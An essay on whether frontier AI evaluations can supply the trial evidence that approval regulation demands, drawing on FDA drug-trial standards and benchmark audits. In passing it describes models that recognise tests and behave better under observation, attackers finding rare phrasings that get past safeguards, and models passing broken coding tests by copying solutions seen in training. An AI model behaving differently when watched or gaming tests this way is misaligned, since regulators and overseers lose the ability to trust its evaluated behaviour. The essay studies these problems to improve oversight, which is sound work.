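# Can frontier AI evaluations supply the trial evidence that approval regulation requires?

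## What an approval regulator asks of evidence

Under approval regulation, a firm may not release a product until a public authority has examined the results of required tests and approved the release. Medicines are the best-known case, and new types of aircraft go through a similar process. Lawmakers, researchers and company heads have proposed the same treatment for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for such a regime, reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly supported the idea. Bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would make the release of these models depend on government evaluation. If one of them passes, officials will have to allow or refuse a release based on existing tests, so it matters how much those tests can prove.

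Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation by two combined powers. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. A rule that only requires developers to disclose their results does not give the regulator the second power. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain large models to report test results but did not make release depend on them. Audits and technical standards can also make firms test more without giving anyone the power to refuse. Many licensing rules lack the first power because they restrict who may enter a market without requiring experiments.

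Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's testing requirements and its power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A regulator that can refuse a product can also dictate how the firm tests it, because the firm needs particular results to win approval. The regulator usually wants more proof than the firm would want for itself, so firms run more experiments than they would choose to. A company with other products in development also has reason to behave well towards the regulator that will judge them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this arrangement carries over simply to frontier AI, but medicine is still the fullest example of the evidence such a regulator demands.

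### One drug, from animals to a decision

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. More than 100 people died, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring safety tests before a drug went on sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, it also required manufacturers to prove their drugs effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. Today, under the section of the U.S. Code headed *New drugs*, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must include full reports of the applicant's investigations.

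Suppose a company has a new molecule for heart failure. It tests the molecule on animals first, then registers it with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an investigational new drug before giving it to people. In Phase I, a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy, take the drug so that doctors can look for basic toxicity. In Phase II, perhaps a few hundred patients take it, which gives the first signs of benefit and helps the company choose a dose. Phase III contains the pivotal trial, which approval depends on and which often has thousands of patients. A computer randomly assigns each patient to the drug or a placebo, on top of ordinary treatment, and neither patient nor doctor knows which. The company has written down beforehand that it will compare deaths and hospital admissions in the two groups over, say, two years.

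FDA sees these trials and their results at about the same time as the company, though less precisely. The company then compiles the trial reports, manufacturing data and other material into a new drug application, or dossier, on which FDA bases its decision. FDA must find both that the drug works and that it is safe for its intended use, which means judging that its benefits outweigh its harms. A trial large enough to establish whether the drug works may be too small or too short to establish whether it is safe.

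After approval, the regulator can still demand further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. But follow-up is the weak part of the system, so a regulator that approves a product before the evidence is complete may wait a long time for the rest. For drugs approved in 2008, firms made 85 commitments to do further studies and had fulfilled 26 of them five years later, according to a count cited by Carpenter and Ezell.

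### The legal standard

Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes a drug's approval depend on "substantial evidence" that it works. The definition, quoted in FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the effect its label claims. The purpose of these investigations, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (*Adequate and well-controlled studies*), is to distinguish the drug's effect from everything else that could produce the same result, such as a spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect, or biased observation.

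Heart failure patients who enter a trial during a bad spell will often improve whether or not the treatment works, so a company testing a drug needs a control group that resembles the treated patients in everything except the drug. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, and blinding keeps people's hopes from influencing the measurements. FDA recognises several sorts of control: a placebo, no treatment, a different dose, an existing drug, or patients from outside the trial, for instance from older records. Comparison with outside patients is the riskiest. FDA can accept it where doctors know the course of the untreated disease well, the outside patients closely resemble the treated ones, the outcome is objective, and the effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

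Poor execution can also undermine a good design. One of FDA's examples is a placebo-controlled trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. An effect of the drug reveals to patients which pill they are taking, and those who know they have the real drug may try harder.

The primary endpoint is the outcome used to judge whether a trial succeeded. FDA prefers a clinical endpoint, which measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. It expects the company to specify the endpoint and the main statistical analysis before the results come in, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. This keeps the company from choosing an endpoint that the drug passed by luck. By convention, a drug passes if a useless substance would do as well by luck no more than 2.5% of the time (a one-sided significance level of 0.025). If a company measured twenty unrelated outcomes on a useless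 drug and chose its endpoint afterwards, it would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) of finding at least one that passed.

### One trial or two

Repeating a trial also guards against luck. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, write that a drug with no effect will pass a single trial 250 times in 10,000. It will pass both of two independent trials about 6 times in 10,000, since 0.025 × 0.025 is 0.000625.

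The second trial prevents more mistaken approvals when more useless drugs reach the trial stage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and each trial detects a working drug nine times out of ten. After one trial, 90 working drugs pass along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so one approval in five is a mistake. A second trial cuts mistakes to fewer than one approval in a hundred, but it also rejects nine more working drugs. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, a single trial would keep mistakes below 3% of approvals.

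Prasad and Makary base their argument on that last possibility. When they wrote, Makary was FDA commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products, and they announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the agency's new default. They argue that biologists now understand how most new drugs act, so a drug that reaches a pivotal trial already has considerable support. They said FDA might still ask for a second trial where the drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or the first trial has some defect.

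FDA's position in 2026 is less clear than that announcement. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. The draft guidance of June 2026 treats that route as normal, and the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads it as the new default. A legal analysis on the site Mondaq, *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), disagrees because the draft does not explicitly endorse a one-trial default and Prasad and Makary have both left the agency. In July the acting commissioner promised to return to conventional ways of announcing policy, as BioCentury reported in *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026).

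Mondaq's is the better reading of the text, because the draft is non-binding and leaves FDA free to ask for a second trial. But FDA's practice had changed long before the draft. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined the novel drugs that FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study.

In the draft, FDA also considers that two trials of different design may be more persuasive than an exact repeat, because identical trials can share an unnoticed flaw. When there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work, FDA may require a stricter significance level for a single trial.

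### Surrogate endpoints

Trials that measure survival must wait years for enough deaths to occur. Companies therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the outcome that matters, as tumour shrinkage does for survival. This gives an answer sooner and with fewer patients, but the answer is reliable only to the extent that the surrogate predicts the outcome.

To validate a surrogate, researchers need trials, preferably of several drugs, that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The trials have to show that when a drug changes the surrogate, the outcome changes accordingly. A correlation between the two in patients is not enough. At FDA, a validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit can support accelerated approval, a faster route with its own criteria.

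The standard example of a surrogate failing comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats die sooner than those who have few, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It enrolled only patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed the beats, so the treatment had succeeded on the surrogate before the comparison began. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. Although the extra beats predicted death, suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely.

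The FDA approved imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, in 2001 based on patients' blood counts, and later evidence supported the decision. Prasad and Makary note that mortality changed dramatically in US cancer statistics as doctors adopted the drug, and that Swedish data showed life expectancy had been restored. They chose a famous success to support their own policy, and the confirmation came only after approval. Still, the FDA had more than a correlation to rely on, because scientists understood how the drug attacked the disease.

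### When "no difference" means something

A trial can also miss a real effect. To avoid this, it needs assay sensitivity, which Guideline E10 of the International Council for Harmonisation defines as the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The Council is a body in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical standards.

Patients in depression trials often improve a good deal on placebo, and drugs that work sometimes fail to beat it. If a trial compares a new antidepressant with an established one and both groups improve by ten points on a standard scale, both drugs may have worked equally well. It is also possible that neither did anything in this trial, because the patients were too mildly ill or the interviewers rated them carelessly. FDA makes the same point about non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug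 is not meaningfully worse than an existing one.

Adding a third group on placebo resolves the doubt. The established drug then serves as a positive control, because investigators know it works and can check whether the trial detects its effect. If the established drug beats placebo and the new one does not, the new drug's failure is evidence against it. If neither drug beats placebo, the trial has missed an effect known to be present, so its null result is not evidence against the new drug.

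### Five requirements

Five requirements follow from this practice, and any test must meet them for a regulator to allow or refuse a release based on its results.

1. A valid endpoint. The test measures the outcome that the decision is about, or a surrogate whose link to that outcome researchers have shown. Massengill's drug passed the checks its makers chose, and those checks had nothing to do with poisoning.
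2. A test able to detect what it looks for. Somebody has to show, with a positive control or by an equally good argument, that the effect would have appeared had it been there.
3. Controls and analysis fixed in advance. There is a comparison that separates the product's effect from other causes, and the testers have committed themselves to the main measure and its analysis before seeing the data.
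4. Repeatable results. Another team gets the same answer, preferably by a somewhat different method. FDA now often accepts one trial, but it wants independent support in place of the second.
5. A threshold set beforehand with which the result can be compared. In drug trials this is the significance level or, in a non-inferiority trial, the largest shortfall that would still count as "not meaningfully worse".

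Medicine meets the fifth only in part. The FDA has no fixed number for how large a benefit must be to matter to patients, or for how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit, and it relaxes the significance level for some rare or fatal diseases. Even then, it wants the company to justify the level and agree on it with the agency beforehand.

### Testing an AI model

AI developers and outside testers run two main kinds of test on a model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when pushed. For example, testers might set it a hundred break-in tasks on an isolated computer network and count how many it completes. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, testers might give it office work with an opportunity to cheat and count how often it cheats. Capability results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools,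 further training (fine-tuning) and computing time that testers use to draw out the model's best performance. Elicitation often includes a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to split up tasks. The elicitation gap is how much more a determined user could get out of the model than the testers did.

That gap makes the second requirement matter more for AI than for most drugs. A drug company normally has to show that an effect exists, and a careless trial tends to hurt the company because it blurs the difference between drug and placebo. A developer who wants to release a model usually has to show that something is absent, for example that the model cannot help to build a weapon or does not deceive its users. Careless testing then helps the developer, because weak elicitation and real inability produce the same low score. A drug company would be in roughly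 the same position if it compared its product with an existing drug and left out the placebo.

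## What theory says a passed test can prove

When testers find no dangerous ability in a model, a regulator has to decide how much that result lowers the chance that the ability exists. That depends on how likely the ability was before the test, how often the test would have caught it, and how closely the test resembled the model's later use. Drug regulators have decades of data on the equivalent questions. The main theoretical doubt about approval regulation for AI is whether its regulators can get comparable data.

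### What drug approval takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works in medicine because certain conditions hold there. One is that the product is well defined. A molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so a regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Another is that the regulator knows which firms develop drugs and can see which trials they run.

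Drug reviewers also usually know what could go wrong, can recognise it when it happens, and have probability models for how often it will. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have studied liver damage long enough to have standard ways of measuring it and estimating its likelihood. Because of the size of required trials, many such harms occur often enough for ordinary statistics to apply.

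Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A developer or customer can change a model's abilities after the test by training it further or building a new scaffold around it, and nobody has settled how much change makes it a new product. The firm that deploys a model may not be the one that built it, and may lack the access to test it properly. Refusing release also removes less of the danger than it does with a drug. Few people would want to steal a failed drug, but anyone who copies an unreleased model's weights, the file of numbers that determines its behaviour, can use the model straight away. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would have to approve some training runs as well as releases.

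The larger problem is that testers may not know which harms to test for. The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think the uncertainty about AI may be worse, because some of its harms may not be on anyone's list. Testers tend to look for what they have already imagined. For instance, supervisors' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

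Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the two main obstacles to approval regulation are enforcement and, perhaps more important, the poor fit between AI evaluation and a world of large samples and well-defined risks. They call this mapping "inapposite" and attribute the problem to the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. In drug terms, AI has no validated surrogate endpoint for catastrophe, and researchers cannot check a surrogate against an outcome that has never happened.

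Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this is "an impossibility result". Frontier AI may later meet the conditions through better policy or changes in the industry.

### The case for approving models anyway

*Certified Safe* is more hopeful about approval regulation. Developers design, train, test and release a model in distinct stages, as manufacturers do with aircraft, so a regulator can require approval between stages. The cost of training keeps the number of applications small. Firms that need approval have a reason to share what they know about their models, and a regulator that can refuse or recall a model can act before a large harm occurs.

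The plan's central document is a "certification basis", an idea borrowed from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It lists the requirements a model must meet before release, which the regulator and developer draw up during training. In aviation, these can be as specific as requiring that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, or that a flight attendant can enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. A requirement for an AI model might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard bias test. Each requirement needs a test that reliably distinguishes models that meet it from those that do not, and meeting the whole list must be enough to make release safe.

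*Certified Safe* quotes the "inapposite mapping" objection and replies that a regulator may not need precise probabilities. The regulator could instead require developers to keep the risk below a clearly unacceptable level and make it as low as reasonably practicable. Someone would still need evidence that the risk is below that level. The paper also suggests a protected environment in which developers collect large-scale data, but this would help only to the extent that behaviour there resembles behaviour outside.

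*Certified Safe* classes two parts of its own plan as "deep" challenges: writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them. Even a model that meets each requirement separately could cause harm if several small failures interact. On present evidence, then, *Certified Safe* is close to Carpenter and Ezell, and differs mainly in how much it expects from further research.

The best historical argument for optimism comes from Carpenter and Ezell themselves, who point out that drug regulation also began without mature trial science. A 1906 federal law let the government inspect and remove drugs already on the market, but not refuse them beforehand. Later requirements for approval and proof of effectiveness depended on progress in pharmacology, statistics and the study of trials, as well as on public crises. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration and incident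 reports and ask for more as tests improve.

The comparison with drugs has limits. The first laboratory to test Massengill's drug for toxicity found the poison in it, so the science needed to prevent those deaths existed in 1937, but the law did not require anyone to use it. Nobody has an equally decisive test for whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Drug regulators also learned from disasters that did not threaten society's survival. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI harms might create conditions that are hard to escape, which would make learning from accidents a poor plan.

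### The assumptions behind a clean result

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask what a regulator has to believe before a passed test counts as evidence of safety. In the usual procedure, as they describe it, testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design smaller "proxy" tasks that stand in for each one, and try to get the model to do them. If it cannot, the developer treats the model as safe to release.

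That conclusion needs three assumptions. The list of harms must be complete. The proxy tasks must be necessary steps, so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real harm. And the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. The assumption about proxies is easy to overlook. If testers use writing attack code as a proxy for breaking into a company, a model could fail the test and still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

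Using tests of today's model to show that the next one will be safe to train requires seven assumptions. Two of them are that a milder ability that serves as a warning will appear before the dangerous one, and that the gap between the two will be long enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict the length of that gap, or even show that it exists. This matters for any regime that approves training runs, such as the one *Certified Safe* proposes.

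How far a regulator can justify the assumptions depends on who might do the harm. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, testers need to find only what an attacker could find, not everything the model can do. When the public can reach the model only through a monitored service, testers can gain an advantage by taking a version that has had no safety training and fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights. In a follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart judge that testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state's specialists. They also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or leave abilities undiscovered.

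If the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own, testers must get close to the limit of what the model can do, because there is no human attacker whose efforts they could aim to outdo. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that testers have come close to that limit. Fine-tuning can draw out abilities that people can demonstrate in training examples, so it cannot draw out one that no human has, such as finding a kind of software flaw that nobody has thought of.

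Barnett and Thiergart therefore propose that regulators require developers to list their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justification were inadequate. The proposal usefully makes a hidden judgement visible. It is also severe, because they believe nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator that agreed would have to halt frontier development now.

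### How much a clean test lowers the risk

How much a passed test can prove depends heavily on the assumption that testing draws out a model's abilities. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a regulator examines 1,000 models, of which 100 have a dangerous ability and 900 do not. The table compares a test that catches 90% of the dangerous models with one that catches half of them. Both tests wrongly flag 5% of the harmless models.

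| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Share of passing models that are dangerous | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 67% | 53% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the probability of danger before the test, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, the probability of danger after a clean result is

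*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Before testing, each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Passing the better test lowers that chance to about 1.1%, while passing the weaker one lowers it to slightly more than 5%. The two tests produce identical reports when a model passes, so a regulator that does not know the detection rate cannot tell how much the chance has fallen.

In medicine, a positive control would help supply that rate. For AI, this would mean running the test on models known to have the ability and counting how many the test identifies. That is possible for abilities that some model has shown, or that researchers can train into one. For an ability that no model has shown, the rate is a guess. It could be well below 90%. In one case that Barnett and Thiergart cite, a better scaffold raised the same model's success at exploiting one class of software flaw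 from 5% to 71%.

The starting probability matters as much. If half of the 1,000 models were dangerous, a clean result would leave a 9.5% chance of danger with the better test and 34% with the weaker one. Models become more capable with each generation, so the same clean result on the same test may be much less reassuring for a new model than for its predecessor.

Repeating a weak test helps only if the repeats fail for different reasons. If two fully independent tests each catch half of the dangerous models, a model that passes both has a 3% chance of being dangerous. If both tests use the same inadequate scaffold, the second clean result may add nothing. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give the general reason in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. When two explanations fit all the observations equally well, more observations of the same kind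 cannot decide between them. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. To tell which, a regulator needs a different kind of evidence, such as the result of fine-tuning the model on the task.

### A thousand runs without a failure

Other tests measure how often a model does something it should not, such as giving out dangerous instructions. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, or 0.3% here, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

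A failure rate of 0.3% would produce 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million uses, the developer needs about 3 million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. AI testers have an advantage here because they can run a short automated test millions of times, far more than the number of patients a drug company can enrol. It is harder to establish that those runs satisfy the assumptions behind the formula.

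The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the developer effectively has 20 observations, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 14%. The formula also assumes that the scorer detects every failure. If the scorer misses half of them at random, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

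The runs must also be a fair sample of later use. Mukundan and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee this for open-ended conversation, because what a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's last answer and the design of the product. A tester can assume a probability distribution for all this, but future conversations may not follow it. A sample is easier to defend when the model is used for one narrow task, such as sorting a company's invoices, and the tests use the same kind of documents.

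An attacker breaks the assumption altogether, because attackers do not pick inputs at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 100,000 random runs has a 90% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and pass it on to others. The rule of three does not measure how hard that phrasing is to find. To learn that, a regulator needs testers who search as an attacker would, and it must again ask whether they search better than the attackers do.

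The model can also break the assumption. If it recognises tests and behaves better in them, then 3 million clean runs describe only its behaviour under test. A model that acts over many steps also helps create the situations it later faces, so a small difference early in a task can lead to situations that the test never covered. In both cases, more runs of the same kind would tighten the calculated limit without making it more trustworthy.

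### Why a veto is easier to justify than an approval

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on its abilities, and argue that no amount of testing by current methods can establish an upper bound. A model may fail a task only because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Similarly, a test that gives a model a chance to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved can reveal misbehavior, but cannot show that a model that behaved well would never misbehave.

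The Bayes calculation gives the same result. Suppose the weak test still catches half of the dangerous models, but testers check each apparent success so carefully that they wrongly flag only one harmless model in 1,000. A flagged model is now 98% likely to be dangerous, but a model that passes still has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as before. Careful checking makes a positive result convincing even when the test misses many dangerous models, but the detection rate still limits how much a pass can lower the estimated risk. Such checking is feasible because a success leaves evidence to examine. Testers can read the record of what the model did, repeat the task, and try a new version in case the model had seen the answer in training.

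A veto based only on a positive result would still often have been a mistake, because at the 5% error rate used in the table, a third to a half of the flagged models were harmless. A veto also requires that success at the proxy means the model could probably do the real thing, whereas an approval requires that failure means it could not. A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still be unable to help a novice make one, so a regulator needs some evidence that it can before refusing a release.

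Even so, a regulator can gather that evidence by making the test more realistic, and a single success by the model may be enough, though a single failure could not justify an approval. This is a problem for approval regulation, which normally puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If developers had to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the regulator would refuse any model whose developer could not justify the assumptions behind the test. Barnett and Thiergart recommend this. A regulator that instead approves every model with a clean result accepts those assumptions without anyone having defended them.

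Mukundan and colleagues propose a middle way between the two, called a Validity Case. They designed it for AI systems that make judgements about people, for example in hiring or health care, but its structure also suits claims about a model. The institution that relies on a claim must answer seven questions: what exactly it is claiming, how the observations support that claim, what could undermine the inference, why the evidence applies to the intended setting, how much reliance the evidence justifies, who will answer a challenge, and what would require a new assessment. Where possible, the standard of evidence is set before testing begins.

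The assessor can then reach one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too thin, the institution must gather more evidence, narrow the use, or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim or an important assumption fails, the institution must suspend reliance on the claim and reconsider decisions already made.

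For a frontier model, the most useful finding is one that permits a limited use. An example is that amateurs who reach the model through a monitored service cannot use it to carry out a serious cyberattack. Testers could support that claim if they had a version of the model without safety training, permission to fine-tune it, and positive controls showing that their methods detect the ability. No current test could support the broader claim that the model cannot help anyone carry out such an attack. A regulator could approve the monitored service on the evidence for the narrower claim and still forbid the developer from publishing the weights. If someone then stole the weights, the approval would lose its basis, because the attackers would have the same access as the testers.

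## Automated capability tests as endpoints

Much of the evidence about what frontier models can do comes from automated tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method. An agent task suite is a benchmark in which the model uses tools over many steps, for example to repair a program. Both combine the results of many attempts into one score, and a regulator could write a threshold for that score into a rule.

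### From runs to a score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a reported issue that a human programmer resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the model's fix solves the problem. The second checks that the fix has not broken anything else. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the share of problems it solves.

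FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, works more simply. The model can reason and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and none if it answers wrongly or runs out of computing budget before submitting.

A program marks the answers, so testers can repeat either test easily and get the same verdict on the same answer. People exercise judgement earlier, when they choose the problems and write the tests or the official answers.

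### A surrogate for harm

A regulator wants to know whether releasing a model will lead to harm, and a coding score is only indirect evidence of that. The score is a proxy for skill at writing software, which is itself a proxy for the ability to do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. That ability causes harm only if the defences fail when someone uses it or the model acts on its own.

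Developers have nevertheless tied such scores to levels of risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" level for model autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Tying the score to risk in this way treats it as a surrogate endpoint for harm. Researchers cannot yet validate the whole chain from score to harm, but they can check the first step, whether the score measures the skill. Psychologists call this construct validity, a term they developed for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

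*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences measure what their creators claim. Twenty-nine expert reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did.

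One of their examples shows how a reasonable choice of tasks can mislead. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on them may still fail on questions with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Similarly, a model's score on hacking puzzles with known solutions may not predict how well it would attack a network that people are defending.

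Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The review covers academic papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out the private test suites that developers use for release decisions. Those suites may be better, but a regulator would need to see evidence of that. The review found that 31% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. This may be the most relevant figure for a regulator, because that comparison is the first step in validating a surrogate.

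### Marking the work of agents

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) identifies three further sources of error in agent tests: the tasks may not represent the skill, simulated users may not behave like real ones, and the grader may mark the result wrongly. Caban argues that these losses compound. If the tasks preserve 70% of the valid signal, the simulation 80% and the grading 75%, the test retains 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75).

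Caban presents this formula as a heuristic, not a theorem. He could not calculate the product for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, because nobody had measured the grading part in a usable way. The individual failures he collects are better evidence than the formula. In one benchmark that simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The grader compares the final state of a database with the correct state, so an agent that does nothing passes whenever the right response is to leave the database unchanged. Such an agent is the equivalent of a placebo group and costs almost nothing to run.

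Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters because two graders who each pass 90% of runs at random will agree 82% of the time. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may be lower in the wider literature.

A fixed grading rule avoids disagreement, but it can be consistently wrong. Caban gives the example of a rule that accepts any answer containing the word "Paris" when the question is about the capital of France, including "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." In a study he cites, a grader that searched for matching text agreed with human annotators hardly more than chance would predict, although the humans agreed closely with each other. Such a test gives the same result each time, so it appears to meet the requirement of repeatability but not the requirement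 of a valid endpoint.

Public benchmarks also miss some of the abilities that a regulator would most want to rule out. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Testers who keep their questions private may cover these abilities, but outsiders then find it harder to check the questions for faults.

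### Audits of the questions

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix problems with an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the earlier benchmark, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, covering the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

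The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't include that name, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for extra features, as when a problem described one fault in a mathematical function but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found hard, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If none of those could be solved legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%. Some models passed the faulty tests for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them used information from later release notes for the software. Every frontier model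 that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, which means it had seen those tasks in training, a problem known as contamination.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review that combined AI agents with a human researcher judged 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

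The best model had passed about 587 tasks, or 80.3%. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It could have passed many of these because the tests were lax, and others because it had already seen the answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

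The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had similar trouble, even though experts wrote and peer-reviewed its problems. Epoch AI first estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected June version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. Qualified people had produced the first estimate using a conventional check, so a low reported error rate on a benchmark this difficult is weak reassurance.

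A regulator cannot safely assume that faults that reject correct work offset faults that accept bad work. An overly strict test understates a model's ability, and contamination overstates it. A regulator that sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much each has affected it.

### Time horizons

A percentage on a coding benchmark has no obvious meaning outside the benchmark, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability in units of human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon may take only minutes to complete a task that takes an expert four hours.

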